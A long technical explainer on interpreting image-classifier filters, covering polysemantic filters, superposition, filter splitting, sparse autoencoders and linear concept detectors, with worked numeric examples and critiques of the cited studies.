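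The copy reproduces the geometry of curve detection, but it handles varied colours and textures less well than the original and lacks some of what makes the learned filters work on photographs. Comparing the two on drawn curves also doesn't show how closely they would agree on natural images.

The method is hard to apply widely. Cammarata and colleagues expected to need a week to understand the curve filters but spent months on them, although they say the basic function was clear at first glance. A filter for snow or houses would be harder to study, because two numbers can't describe every variety of house and the filter depends on many layers of earlier filters. The curve experiments also don't measure how much InceptionV1's final answers depend on curves. An engineer could test this by removing all ten filters together and checking which classes the network recognizes less accurately.

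## Filters that respond to several unrelated patterns

Each of InceptionV1's curve filters responds mainly to one pattern, so one label suits it. Other filters, called polysemantic, respond about equally strongly to several unrelated patterns. For example, one filter in a ResNet-50 responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. Any method that looks for a filter's dominant pattern will still return an answer for a polysemantic filter, but the answer will leave out much of what the filter responds to.

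### Why one filter may serve several patterns

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and telling them apart probably takes many more than 1,000 parts, textures and settings. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 512 filters, so if each filter detected only one pattern, the layer could detect at most 512. Combinations of filters can represent more. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks store more concepts than they have filters by giving each concept its own mixture of filters, which they called superposition.

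The smallest example stores three concepts in two filters. The next layer computes *a*₁ − *a*₂ for dogs, *a*₂ − *a*₁ for cars and *a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1 for flowers, then sets negative results to zero.

| Image shows | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Dog score | Car score | Flower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flower | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

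Filter 1 responds equally to dogs and flowers, so it has no dominant pattern. The network still identifies dogs, cars and flowers correctly as long as they appear one at a time, but a dog beside a car gives the same activations as a flower. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely appear together. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a beak and a car mirror.

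They also mention that a network may encode concepts along directions that don't line up with its filters, and that it could do this even with filters to spare. The rotation experiment by Bau and colleagues suggests that training only partly aligns these directions with filters, and Net2Vec (2018) found that most concepts need several filters.

Estimates of how common polysemantic filters are depend on what counts as a separate pattern and on the range of activations examined, as with the earlier figures of 31% and 85% for a ResNet-18. *CoE* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 13 "concept atoms" per filter in a ResNet-152, but it used a vision-language model to describe the top patches by colour, texture, material and brightness as well as by object. A filter for red cars could yield "red", "metal" and "car", so the figure doesn't mean that a typical filter responds to 13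 unrelated patterns.

### Clustering the top patches

A grid of nine images can easily leave out a second pattern. If 80% of a filter's top patches show clocks and 20% show cauliflowers, nine patches drawn at random will include no cauliflowers 13% of the time. A more reliable check has five steps.

1. Collect at least 50 of the filter's top patches, and preferably several hundred.
2. Turn each patch into a vector.
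3. Sort the vectors into two to five clusters with an algorithm such as k-means.
4. Look at a random sample from each cluster.
5. Compare the separation between the clusters with what chance would give.

Step 2 determines what counts as a difference between patches. Vectors from CLIP separate patches that people would describe differently. The activations of all the filters in the same layer separate patches that the network represents differently. The contributions of earlier filters (activation times weight) separate patches that excite the filter by different routes. These options can produce different clusters. For example, a wheel filter's patches may form one cluster with CLIP's vectors but two with contributions, if different earlier filters respond to wheels seen from the front and from the side.

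K-means always returns as many clusters as the user requests, even if the patches form a single group. The silhouette coefficient measures how separate the clusters are. For each patch it is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is the average distance to patches in the same cluster and *b* the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. If *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5, the result is 0.6. Splitting a single group in two also gives a positive average, so the number means little without a comparison. One way to get a comparison is to reduce the vectors to a few dimensions, draw random points from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same mean and spread, and cluster those in the same way. If the real patches have a higher silhouette than 95 out of 100 random sets, they probably form more than one group.

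### Visualising each cluster separately

Synthesised images also tend to miss some of a filter's patterns, because runs of activation maximisation from different random starts usually produce the same picture. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) sort a unit's images into ten clusters, average the 15 images nearest the centre of each, and run activation maximisation from each blurred average instead of a random start. For a hidden filter, they cluster the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activate it most.

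In CaffeNet, the output unit for "grocery store" gave separate pictures of rows of produce, a cashier and a shop front. Pictures for filters in the first two layers showed no noticeable variety. From the third layer on, the pictures differed in rotation, pose and colour, and in later layers also in the number and kind of objects. The researchers picked the hidden units by hand, so these examples don't show how common such variety is.

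Most of these differences are facets of one concept, as with red and green peppers, but facets can be hard to tell from unrelated patterns. The picture generated for one unit in a fully connected layer seemed to blend a turtle with a scuba diver, and the 15 images that activated the unit most also included whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that "something underwater" may describe it best, but two further visualisation methods didn't settle whether the unit had one abstract meaning or several. Testing it on new photographs could help. If the unit also responds to a shipwreck on the seabed with no animals or divers in view, "underwater" is the better label. Otherwise, it is safer to list the things it responds to.

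The user chooses the number of clusters, so getting ten pictures isn't evidence that the filter responds to ten patterns. The starting image also supplies colours and a layout, which may account for some of the differences between the pictures. Sometimes very different starting images produce the same result. For one unit, averages resembling a photocopier and a truck both turned into a yellow dog.

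### The Polysemanticity Index

Inspecting clusters by eye is too slow for thousands of filters. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, propose a score that combines three kinds of evidence from a filter's 50 top patches:

- *S*, the silhouette of the best grouping of their CLIP vectors into two to five clusters
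- *Q*, how closely the clusters match the class labels of the images that the patches came from
- *D*, how clearly CLIP can name each cluster, measured as the gap between its best and second-best matches among 1,602 phrases

They compare each score with 20 randomised versions and convert the difference, in standard deviations, to a value between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance. The index is the product of the three values. A filter at chance on all three scores gets 0.5³ = 0.125. A filter two standard deviations above chance on all three gets 0.88³ = 0.68, and one that is two standard deviations above chance on two scores but at chance on the third gets 0.88² × 0.5 = 0.39.

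In an ImageNet ResNet-50, filters in the last of the four main blocks scored much higher than those in the block before, with a median above that block's 75th percentile. Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemantic filters become more common with depth. But two of the score's three parts favour later layers for another reason. Filters in the earlier block respond to things like fur and stripes, which occur in many classes, so their clusters can't match class labels well even if a filter responds to two unrelated textures. The result may show only that patterns in later layers are easier to name and closer to the classes.

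The index also doesn't directly measure whether the clusters are unrelated. A dog filter whose patches split into terriers and spaniels could score well on all three parts, because *D* is higher when the clusters have clear names, even if those names are related.

The test against chance also has a problem. For *S*, the paper describes the randomised versions as random rotations of the patch vectors. Rotation preserves all distances, so it should not change the silhouette. Yet Gupta and Kumar report that *S* perfectly separates real filters from randomised ones in the last block. Either the procedure differed from the description or something other than clustering produced the result.

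For ten high-scoring filters, they also replaced the strongest patch in an image with another patch and measured the filter's response. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by an average of 0.15 of the filter's typical range, while a patch from the filter's other cluster lowered it. This is odd because both clusters come from the filter's 50 strongest responses. The result shows that the clusters affect the filter differently, but it doesn't clearly show that the filter responds to both patterns in the same setting.

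The ranking of filters is unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 gave a rank correlation of only about 0.42 with the original ranking, and changing the text model gave a correlation of 0.21 for *D*. All this evidence comes from the paper that introduced the index, and the depth result comes from two blocks of one network. The score is reasonable for choosing which filters to inspect first, but using it to count polysemantic filters should wait for an independent test on other networks, with people judging whether the clusters are unrelated.

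### Splitting a filter by its inputs

If two patterns reach a filter through different earlier filters, it is possible to separate them by those inputs. Here are invented contributions for a filter that responds to clocks and cauliflowers:

| Earlier filter | Clock image | Cauliflower image |
|---|---|---|
| Segmented digits | 6 | 0 |
| Bumpy texture | 0 | 5 |
| Pale shape on a dark background | 2 | 2 |
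| Total | 8 | 7 |

PURE, which Dreyer and colleagues introduced in 2024, clusters such contributions and uses the clusters to identify which pattern activates the filter each time. It is safe because it leaves the network unchanged, but it creates no separate filters that an engineer could visualise or remove.

Hesse and colleagues rewrite the network instead. For each filter that matters to at least two classes, they compute the average contributions of earlier filters for each class. If the cosine similarity between two classes' contributions is below 0.5, they treat the filter as polysemantic. The similarity is 0.12 in the table, and it was 0.47 for the real filter that responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers.

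They then replace the filter with three copies. The clock copy loses its connection to the bumpy texture, the cauliflower copy loses its connection to the digits, and a residual copy keeps only the shared input. The network adds the clock and cauliflower copies and subtracts the residual copy, so that the shared input counts once. For a clock image this gives 8 + 2 − 2 = 8, as before, so the network's output doesn't change.

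Hesse and colleagues tested this on the penultimate layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 and measured the results on separate images. Each new filter had on average 114% or 125% of the original activation on images of its intended class, and −9% or −21% on images of the other class. MACO images of the clock and cauliflower filters also looked more distinct after the split, although the clock image still contained faint cauliflower patterns.

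These averages cover every filter in the layer that met the definition, but don't show what share of the layer's filters met it. The definition depends on class labels, so it misses filters that respond to two unrelated patterns within one class. It may also treat a car filter as responding to separate patterns if one class mostly shows cars from the front and another from the side.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for class labels. It clusters the contributions behind a unit's strongest activations with an algorithm that determines the number of clusters automatically. Each cluster gets its own subunit, which takes the inputs that clearly belong to that cluster and an equal share of the rest. In the clock example, the two subunits would give 7 and 1 on the clock image, which add up to the original 8. Because the sum never changes, accuracy stays the same and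 the split is safe to use, but a meaningless split with the same sum would also preserve accuracy.

Bağcı and colleagues checked whether DUNE's splits were meaningful by comparing them with random splits of the same units. Their main network was DINOv2-B, a vision transformer. They scored how similar a unit's top 100 images were. The original units and the random splits both scored 36, while DUNE's subunits scored 65. In one configuration, DUNE split 673 of the layer's 768 units, or 88%. This share depends on the settings and includes units whose clusters may be facets of one concept.

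The subunits were also tested by setting to zero those that most supported a chosen object, such as a cake, while LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images in words, wrote captions. In one setting, the object disappeared from 54% of captions, and 67% of the other objects stayed. Suppressing original units strongly enough to remove the object from 55% of captions left only 41% of the others. This is better evidence than the similarity of top images because it shows that the subunits have more separate effects than the original units.

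DUNE works only on fully connected layers and 1×1 convolutional filters, so it can't split the 3×3 filters of VGG-16. Processing one layer of DINOv2-B took 26 to 30 hours on an A100 GPU.

### Sparse autoencoders

The methods above keep the filter as the starting point. A sparse autoencoder starts from the whole layer and looks for directions, or mixtures of filters, that each have one meaning. It approximates the layer's activations *x* at one position as

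*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ,

where *b* is a constant, each *d* is a direction and each *f* shows how active that feature is. There are usually several times as many features as filters. Training reduces the error of the approximation and, in the standard version, adds a penalty *λ* on the sum of the *f* values, so that only a few features are active at once.

In the example with two filters, the autoencoder could describe the activations (1, 1) with a flower feature alone or with a dog feature and a car feature together. If all directions have length 1, the penalty is √2 for the flower feature and 2 for the pair, so it favours the flower feature even when the picture shows a dog beside a car.

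*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applies this method to the network's five early layers, with two to eight times as many features as filters. Some features closely match the known curve detectors. Others respond to curves at orientations that no single filter covers. Tests with artificial drawings of curves confirmed this. The layer already contained this information, but it was spread across filters that looked vague or polysemantic.

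The autoencoders also split some confusing filters. For example, one filter that responds to curves in two very different orientations became three features: one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. With a larger *λ*, the third feature became weaker and the other two stronger. This suggests that the third was an artefact, but it also means that the features depend on the user's choice of *λ*.

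The paper presents examples and doesn't claim to be systematic. It doesn't measure how often a feature is clearer than the best filter, or whether the network's outputs depend on the new curve detectors. It covers only one branch of filters in two of the five layers.

Bağcı and colleagues report more recent figures for the last layers of two larger networks. The table compares DUNE with Matching Pursuit, one of the strongest sparse autoencoders they tested. ConvNeXtV2 is the only convolutional network in the study.

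| Network | Measure | Original units | DUNE | Matching Pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B | Similarity of top images | 36 | 65 | 57 |
| | Correlation with a one-concept label | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| | Accuracy | 84.3% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | Similarity of top images | 10 | 33 | 30 |
| | Correlation with a one-concept label | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| | Accuracy | 86.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |

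For the convolutional network, the sparse autoencoder seems the better choice. It barely reduces the network's accuracy, and a single label predicts the activations of its features much better than those of DUNE's subunits. Three vision-language models compared grids of top images and ranked DUNE fourth out of six for this network, behind three of the autoencoders. No people judged the images for either network.

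Training the same autoencoder again can produce different features. When Bağcı and colleagues trained each type of autoencoder three times on the same DINOv2 activations, the average similarity between matched features ranged from 13% for the simplest type to 87% for one designed to be stable. DUNE reached 92%. A feature that appears in only one run is weak evidence of what the network has learned, so it's worth training at least twice and keeping the features that recur.

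### One label, several labels or no label

A single label is enough if the patches form one group, or if the groups are variants of one concept that has a name. For example, a filter that responds to red, green and yellow peppers is a pepper filter. The label should still pass the earlier tests on images from every group, because it may be too broad.

A filter needs several labels if its top patches form two or three well-separated groups and no common description passes testing. Each label needs its own test and should be listed with its share of the strong activations. The labels for one ResNet-50 filter that Gupta and Kumar examined would be "columns and other vertical structures, 54% of top patches; foliage, 46%". Removing the filter is a further check: if a filter helps the network recognize both clocks and cauliflowers, the scores for both classes should change, although other filters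 may hide the effect.

It makes sense to stop studying the single filter when the clusters change with the number of patches or the choice of vectors, or when there are so many clusters that the list no longer predicts anything. What to study instead depends on the purpose. An engineer who has traced an error to the filter and wants to remove only the part responsible can split the filter. A sparse autoencoder is more useful for listing what a layer contains without choosing concepts in advance. Attaching a detector to the whole layer is simpler if the only question is whether the layer registers clocks.

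## Attaching a concept detector to a trained network

A detector trained on a whole layer's activations can show whether the layer contains information about clocks, even if no single filter detects them. Training the detector does not change the network's weights.

### The procedure

1. Define the concept in writing, including borderline cases. For "clock", this means deciding whether wristwatches, sundials and a phone showing the time count.
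2. Collect images that contain the concept (positives) and images that don't (negatives). The negatives should include similar things, such as compasses and dinner plates, and places where clocks often hang.
3. Divide the images into training, validation and test sets. Near-duplicates, such as frames from one video, belong in the same set.
4. Run every image through the frozen network and save the activations of several layers.
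5. Train a detector on each layer's activations, and use the validation images to choose the layer and the settings.
6. Measure the chosen detector once on the test images.

Averaging each activation map in VGG-16's last convolutional layer gives 512 numbers per image, so the numbers for 10,000 images fit in a file of only about 20 megabytes, which can be reused for hundreds of concepts. The layer must be chosen without using the test images, because whichever of the 13 layers scores best on any one set of images does so partly by luck.

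### One detector by hand

Suppose a layer has three filters, and their average activations on one picture are 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0. A trained clock detector has the weights 1.2, −0.8 and 0.5 and a bias (a constant that it always adds) of −1.0. The score is

(1.2 × 2.0) + (−0.8 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 1.0) − 1.0 = 2.4 − 0.4 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 1.5.

The sigmoid function, *σ*(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), turns the score into a probability. Here it gives 0.82, so the detector reports a clock. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5.

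Logistic regression, the most common way to train such a detector, corrects the weights after each mistake. If the picture contains no clock, the probability is too high by 0.82. The program multiplies this error by each activation and by a small step size, such as 0.1, and subtracts the result from the corresponding weight. The weights become 1.04, −0.84 and 0.42, and the bias becomes −1.08. The same picture now gets a probability of 0.73. The program makes thousands of these corrections, over all the training images, to reach the final weights.

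The probability also depends on how common clocks were in training. If clocks appeared in half the training pictures but appear in only 1% of the pictures the detector is used on, the engineer should subtract log(99), or about 4.6, from every score. The score of 1.5 then becomes −3.1, and the probability falls from 0.82 to 0.04.

### One filter against many

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tested how much a detector gains by combining filters instead of relying on the best one. They used Broden, the labelled images behind Network Dissection, and mostly studied an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each of 1,189 concepts, they trained a detector that classifies whole images:

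*f*(*x*) = *σ*(*b* + *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*m*ₙ),

where *m*ₖ is the mean of filter *k*'s activation map. This is the calculation in the clock example. They drew positives and negatives equally often in training and measured accuracy on a balanced set, where guessing gives 50%.

For the 682 concepts with masks, they also trained a detector that segments the image. At each position in the map it computes

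*M* = *σ*(*w*₁*t*₁ + *w*₂*t*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*t*ₙ),

where *t*ₖ is 1 if filter *k*'s activation is among its top 0.5% and 0 otherwise. The detector marks the position if *M* is above 0.5. With the weights 1.2, −0.8 and 0.5, a position where filters 1 and 3 are strongly active gets *σ*(1.7) = 0.85 and counts as part of the concept. A position where only filter 2 is strongly active gets *σ*(−0.8) = 0.31 and doesn't. Setting one weight to 1 and the rest to 0 gives almost the same mask as Network Dissection, so the two approaches are easy to compare.

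Combinations did better on average in both tasks, starting from the first layer. Even for colours, which seem simple enough for one filter, they did up to four times as well. This table gives the share of concepts for which the learned combination at least equalled the best single filter on validation images:

| AlexNet layer | Segmenting | Classifying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
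| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Fong and Vedaldi then kept only the filters with the largest weights, positive or negative, and trained the detectors again. In the last convolutional layer, which has 256 filters, performance levelled off at these points:

| Task | Type of concept | Number of filters |
|---|---|---|
| Segmenting | materials and parts | 8 |
| | objects | 16 |
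| | colours | 128 |
| Classifying | scenes | about 15 |
| | most other types | by 50 |

For materials and parts, segmentation got worse when the detector had more filters, although it could have ignored the extra ones by giving them zero weight. The figure of eight therefore doesn't mean that a layer stores a material in eight filters. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the worse results to unstable training on difficult concepts. The way they scored errors during training may have contributed. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, point out that this scoring method differs from standard cross-entropy, the usual measure for logistic regression, and can leave training stuck at a poor solution. They suggest cross-entropy or a measure of overlap instead.

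The classification test may also understate what one filter can do. It used the filter with the largest weight in the full detector, which isn't necessarily the one that works best alone.

The best single filter often misses the concept completely. For "dog" and "train", its mask had an IoU of zero on many images that contained the concept, often because no activation passed the threshold. Network Dissection adds up pixels over the whole dataset, which hides these misses. For "dog" and "airplane", masks from the learned combinations of filters were still informative on most of the images where they fitted worst.

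A single filter can also detect many concepts. About 15% of the first layer's filters were the best choice for at least 20 concepts in segmentation and at least 30 in classification. One filter in the last layer was active on the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Combining filters improved segmentation five- to sixfold in networks trained without human labels, compared with two- to fourfold in networks trained with them. This suggests that networks trained without labels spread concepts over more filters.

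### Concept activation vectors

A linear detector's weights form a vector, called the concept activation vector (CAV), with one number for each activation the detector reads. Kim and colleagues introduced the name in 2018 with TCAV, a method that also measures how sensitive a class score is to the concept. To build a CAV, an engineer trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of positive examples from those of negative examples, then takes the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The clock detector's CAV is (1.2, −0.8, 0.5), or (0.79, −0.52, 0.33) after scaling to length 1.

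The negative examples help determine the vector. A "striped" vector trained against random photographs may respond to any strong texture, while one trained against dotted and chequered patterns has to pick out stripes.

Comparing CAVs from the same layer shows which concepts a detector treats as similar. In Fong and Vedaldi's segmentation detectors, the vector closest to "dog" was "cat", with a cosine similarity of 0.81. In their classification detectors, it was "muzzle", at 0.73. This makes sense because a muzzle is good evidence that a picture contains a dog, but doesn't show which pixels belong to the dog. Fong and Vedaldi also added and subtracted vectors. "Grass" plus "blue" minus "green" was closest to "sky", but the match was weak, with a similarity of only 0.17.

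TCAV finds the boundary with a support vector machine, which maximizes the gap between the two groups (Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid, 2021, *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*). Net2Vec uses logistic regression, which gives a probability and is easier to apply at every position in a map.

A simpler option is to subtract the average activations of the negatives from those of the positives. This difference of means needs no training, but it can fail when something else also drives the filters. In this invented example, filter 1 responds to snow and to bright light, and filter 2 responds only to bright light:

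| Picture | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Score from difference of means | Filter 1 − filter 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, dim | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Snow, bright | 6 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| No snow, dim | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No snow, bright | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

The average is (4, 2) with snow and (2, 2) without it, so the difference is (2, 0) and the score doesn't depend on filter 2. A bright picture without snow then scores higher than a dim one with snow. Logistic regression can learn to subtract the brightness, which separates the two groups perfectly.

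A CAV's weights are easy to misread. In the example, filter 2 is no less active on snow than on other pictures, and its negative weight only corrects filter 1. The difference of means better describes how activations change when snow is present, but logistic regression is usually the better detector. With few images, the difference of means can detect better because it is less able to fit chance patterns in the data.

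### One answer per image or one per position

A detector for whole images can use every value in a layer or one average per filter. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, notes that TCAV uses every value and that later methods average each filter's map to save memory. In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, a detector needs 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 weights to use every value, but only 512 to use the averages. Averaging also weakens the signal from small objects, as it does when ranking images.

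A detector that works position by position avoids this and shows where the concept is. It applies the same 512 weights at each position, so it is a convolutional filter one position wide. However, someone has to draw masks for the training images. Schwalbe warns that labels for whole images are a poor basis for locating a concept, even with methods that highlight the parts of an image that matter most.

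A single position may also cover too little of a large concept, so the detector learns a local pattern, such as a nostril instead of a whole nose. In 2020, Schwalbe and Schels proposed letting the detector use a window of several positions as input, large enough to cover the whole concept.

Rabold and colleagues used such windows to find eyes, mouths and noses. They first trained an AlexNet, a VGG-16 and a ResNeXt-50 (a relative of ResNet) to distinguish normal faces from collages with the features in the wrong places. All three were over 99% accurate. For each concept, they trained and validated a detector on 452 images with masks and tested it on 48. The detector had to predict, at every position, whether the window there covered enough of the feature.

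Every concept reached an IoU above 0.22 in its best layer. This is far above Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04, but the match is still rough. Rabold and colleagues attribute the roughness partly to the coarse activation maps.

Training the same detector several times gave different weight vectors, which makes it hard to interpret any one of them. For each concept and layer, Rabold and colleagues therefore trained 15 detectors on different parts of the data, scaled their vectors to the same length so that longer ones wouldn't count for more, and averaged them. The combined detector did as well as a typical single one or slightly better.

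A program that searches for logical rules then took the positions of the detected features as input. For VGG-16, it produced the rule that a picture is a face if it has a nose above a mouth and another feature above the nose. This rule agreed with the network on 99.6% of 1,998 test images. But the network was nearly always right, so any correct rule for sorting these collages would agree with it almost as often. The result shows that the detectors located the features well enough to support a rule, but it doesn't show that the network follows that rule.

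The collages also made the task easier than ordinary photographs would have. Each face had one nose, one mouth and two eyes, and Rabold and colleagues say their method requires a concept to vary little in size.

### One vector for each image

Cars appear at very different sizes in images, and a layer may represent near and distant ones differently, but a single "car" vector has to fit both. Mikriukov and colleagues found that training the vector on even 50 to 100 images can average out the less common variants.

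They instead fit a separate vector, called a local concept embedding, for each image. For each photograph of a car, they search for the weights that make the combined activation map best match the car's mask. They then cluster the vectors. In several networks, the vectors for "car" included groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars. Averaging the vectors in one group gives a detector for that kind of car, which also works on new images.

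The vectors can also show which concepts a layer confuses. A cluster's purity is the share of its vectors that come from its most common concept, so a cluster with vectors from six cars, three trucks and one bus has a purity of 6/10. In one layer of DETR, a network that locates objects, Mikriukov and colleagues found a cluster that mixed bicycles with motorcycles and another that mixed capybaras with bears. Some confusion comes from the labels instead of the network, for example when annotators mark the same vehicle as both a car and a truck. A vector far from all the others for its concept may point to a wrong label or an unusual picture.

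Each vector describes how the concept differs from the background in one picture, so weights that separate a cat from a sofa may not separate it from a dog. This makes a single vector a poor general cat detector, but it is useful for finding similar scenes, such as other cats in front of monitors.

A good match between one vector and one mask proves little. In a layer with 512 filters and 196 positions, the program can adjust more weights than there are positions to match, so it could probably fit even a random mask. Mikriukov and colleagues argue that linear detectors are too simple to overfit in this way. An engineer can check by fitting vectors to masks moved to the wrong part of the picture. If those vectors form equally clear groups, the groups for near and distant cars are not evidence that the network distinguishes between them.

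### Choosing the layer

The best layer depends on the concept and on whether the detector has to locate it. In Net2Vec, later layers generally gave better results, except for colours. But deeper layers often have coarser maps. GoogLeNet's last layer, with 7 × 7 positions, segmented concepts worse than VGG-16's last layer, with 14 × 14. An earlier GoogLeNet layer, also with 14 × 14 positions, did better than both. Rabold and colleagues left out layers with small receptive fields. Among the remaining layers, they found facial features most easily in the earlier ones, though the best layer differed between features.

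Training a detector on every layer is therefore worthwhile. Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues (2025) do this in *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*, fitting a logistic regression to averaged activations for each concept at each layer. They then average each detector's probabilities over all images of a class. If snow appears in 80% of husky photographs and a layer's snow detector gives huskies an average of 0.8, the layer has preserved the link between snow and huskies. They use CLIP to label which photographs contain snow instead of labelling them by hand, but the detectors also learn CLIP's mistakes.

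### How many images to collect

A linear detector with 512 weights and a bias can usually separate 513 images into any two groups. With 200 training images, it would probably reach 100% accuracy even with random labels. High training accuracy on so few images is therefore not evidence that the detector has learned the concept.

Net2Vec found that in AlexNet's last layer, combining filters classified 133 concepts worse than using a single filter. Of these concepts, 103 had at most 20 positive training images, and all but one had fewer than 100. In segmentation, the concepts for which the combination did worse mostly had between 10 and 100 training images or covered less than 1% of the picture on average.

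A hundred varied positive examples is a reasonable minimum for a detector that takes a few hundred averages as input, and several hundred are better. With fewer, the engineer can penalise large weights, keep only the 10 or 20 most useful filters, or use the difference of means. The test set also needs enough positives, because a detector that finds 18 of 20 clocks could plausibly have a true hit rate anywhere from 70% to 97%.

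### Reusing the network's remaining layers

A weighted sum can't detect every concept. If a concept is present when exactly one of two filters is active, no choice of weights works, because each filter has to count for the concept when it is active alone and against it when the other is active too. Detecting concepts in early layers can pose a similar problem, since a word or an object is still spread over many edges in varying positions.

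Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, build a more powerful detector from the network itself. They copy all the layers after the one under study, replace the final outputs with a yes-or-no output for the concept, and train the copy on examples with and without the concept. The earlier layers stay frozen. The copy starts with the original weights, so it needs fewer examples.

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili tested this on an AlexNet trained to classify pictures of cats and dogs. Each picture had the correct word, "cat" or "dog", as a caption, in varying sizes and at varying angles. The researchers trained detectors for the "cat" caption on the third layer, then scored how well the outputs of the detectors and the network followed the rule that a dog picture never has that caption. A score of 0.5 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

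With the copied layers, the score was 0.78 for the rule that a picture classified as a dog lacks the "cat" caption, and 0.89 for the rule that a picture without this caption is classified as a dog. With a linear detector, these scores were about the same as those for the opposite relationships, so they didn't reveal the link. This result covers one concept in one layer of a network trained on an artificial task, so it shows that a linear detector can miss information but not how often it does.

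The argument for copying the remaining layers is that they limit what the network can extract. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili conclude that if even a retrained copy can't detect the caption, the caption can't have influenced the network's answer. That holds only if training worked as well as it could have, and the copy may fail simply because there were too few images. If the copy does detect the caption, that doesn't show that the original network uses it, because the copy, like any separately trained detector, may use information that the original layers ignore.

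A copy of AlexNet's later layers has tens of millions of weights, while a linear detector on averages has a few hundred. The copied layers give no single vector to compare with other concepts, and they may compute the concept from simple edges. It makes sense to start with a linear detector and use copied layers only if it fails despite plenty of examples. If the linear detector works, the layer already holds the concept in an easily readable form, which is a more specific finding than success with copied layers.

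### Linking detectors to an ontology

Detectors for several concepts can also help to justify a network's answer. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021), in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies Towards Explainable AI*, train small classifiers, called mapping networks, that each connect a network's activations to one concept in an ontology. In a diagram of the method, Leite (2022) shows a selection step that determines which activations each mapping network receives. The ontology then defines the main network's classes in terms of these concepts, with formulas such as

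*C*₁ ≡ *M*₁ ⊔ (*M*₂ ⊓ ¬*M*₃),

which means that an image belongs to class *C*₁ exactly when concept *M*₁ is present, or when *M*₂ is present and *M*₃ is not.

Suppose an ontology defines a ski resort as a place with snow and either a ski lift or skiers. The main network classifies an image as a ski resort, and the mapping networks detect snow and skiers but no lift. A reasoning program can justify the classification with "there is snow and there are skiers". If the mapping networks detect no snow, the networks' outputs conflict with the definition, and the engineer knows that the main network, a mapping network or the definition is wrong.

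A weakness of this method is that the justification comes from reasoning in the ontology, which may not reflect how the main network reasons. The main network may have recognised the resort by its wooden roofs, and the justification would be the same. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite examined whether the mapping networks' results match people's understanding of the concepts. This tests the detectors, but not whether the main network reasons as the ontology does.

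### A language model that reads activations

A separate detector for each concept detects only whether that concept is present. In *Neurons to Words*, Puglisi, Valdés and Metzger (2025) instead trained a language model to take a layer's activations as input and list the shapes in the image. The network they studied classifies handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. Its first layer has eight filters and produces 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 values per image.

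Language models handle long lists of decimals badly, so Puglisi and colleagues replaced each value with one of five letters, from "z" for zero to "v" for very high. This shortened the input from about 20,000 tokens (units of text a language model processes) to about 1,000. They trained two models, Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B, on 15,000 artificial images and 100 hand-labelled digits. Each artificial image contained one to four shapes, drawn from seven kinds such as corners, ellipses and diagonal lines. Training on nine GPUs took two days for Mistral and three for Mixtral.

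On new artificial images, the models scored as follows:

| Measure | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all shapes | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reported shapes that were present | 77% | 69% |
| Share of present shapes that the model reported | 87% | 73% |

The smaller model's two shares match 34 out of 44 and 34 out of 39 exactly, so the test probably had only about 40 shapes to find. With so few shapes, the gap between the models could easily be due to chance.

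The results on real digits were harder to judge because there is no agreed list of the shapes in a handwritten 5. Mixtral produced a description for 18 of 20 digits and correctly noted crossing lines in a 5 and an 8. Mistral gave two different digits almost the same list, with three corners, two vertical lines, three horizontal lines, three diagonals, an anti-diagonal and a crossing. Puglisi and colleagues take Mistral's high shape counts as a sign that it detected the digits' complexity, but the near-identical lists suggest it may have given a standard answer for anything that looked like a digit.

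The experiment covers only the first layer of a very small network, where the activations still resemble the image. A language model might learn to list the same shapes from the pixels, so the result doesn't show that the network represents corners or ellipses. The only comparison was with Mixtral before training, which never produced a description of the artificial images. Seven linear detectors, one for each shape, could test whether the layer holds this information with much less computation. Puglisi and colleagues hope that larger versions could monitor advanced AI systems, but a language model describing deeper layers would need training descriptions of what those layers represent, which is usually what the engineer is trying to find out.

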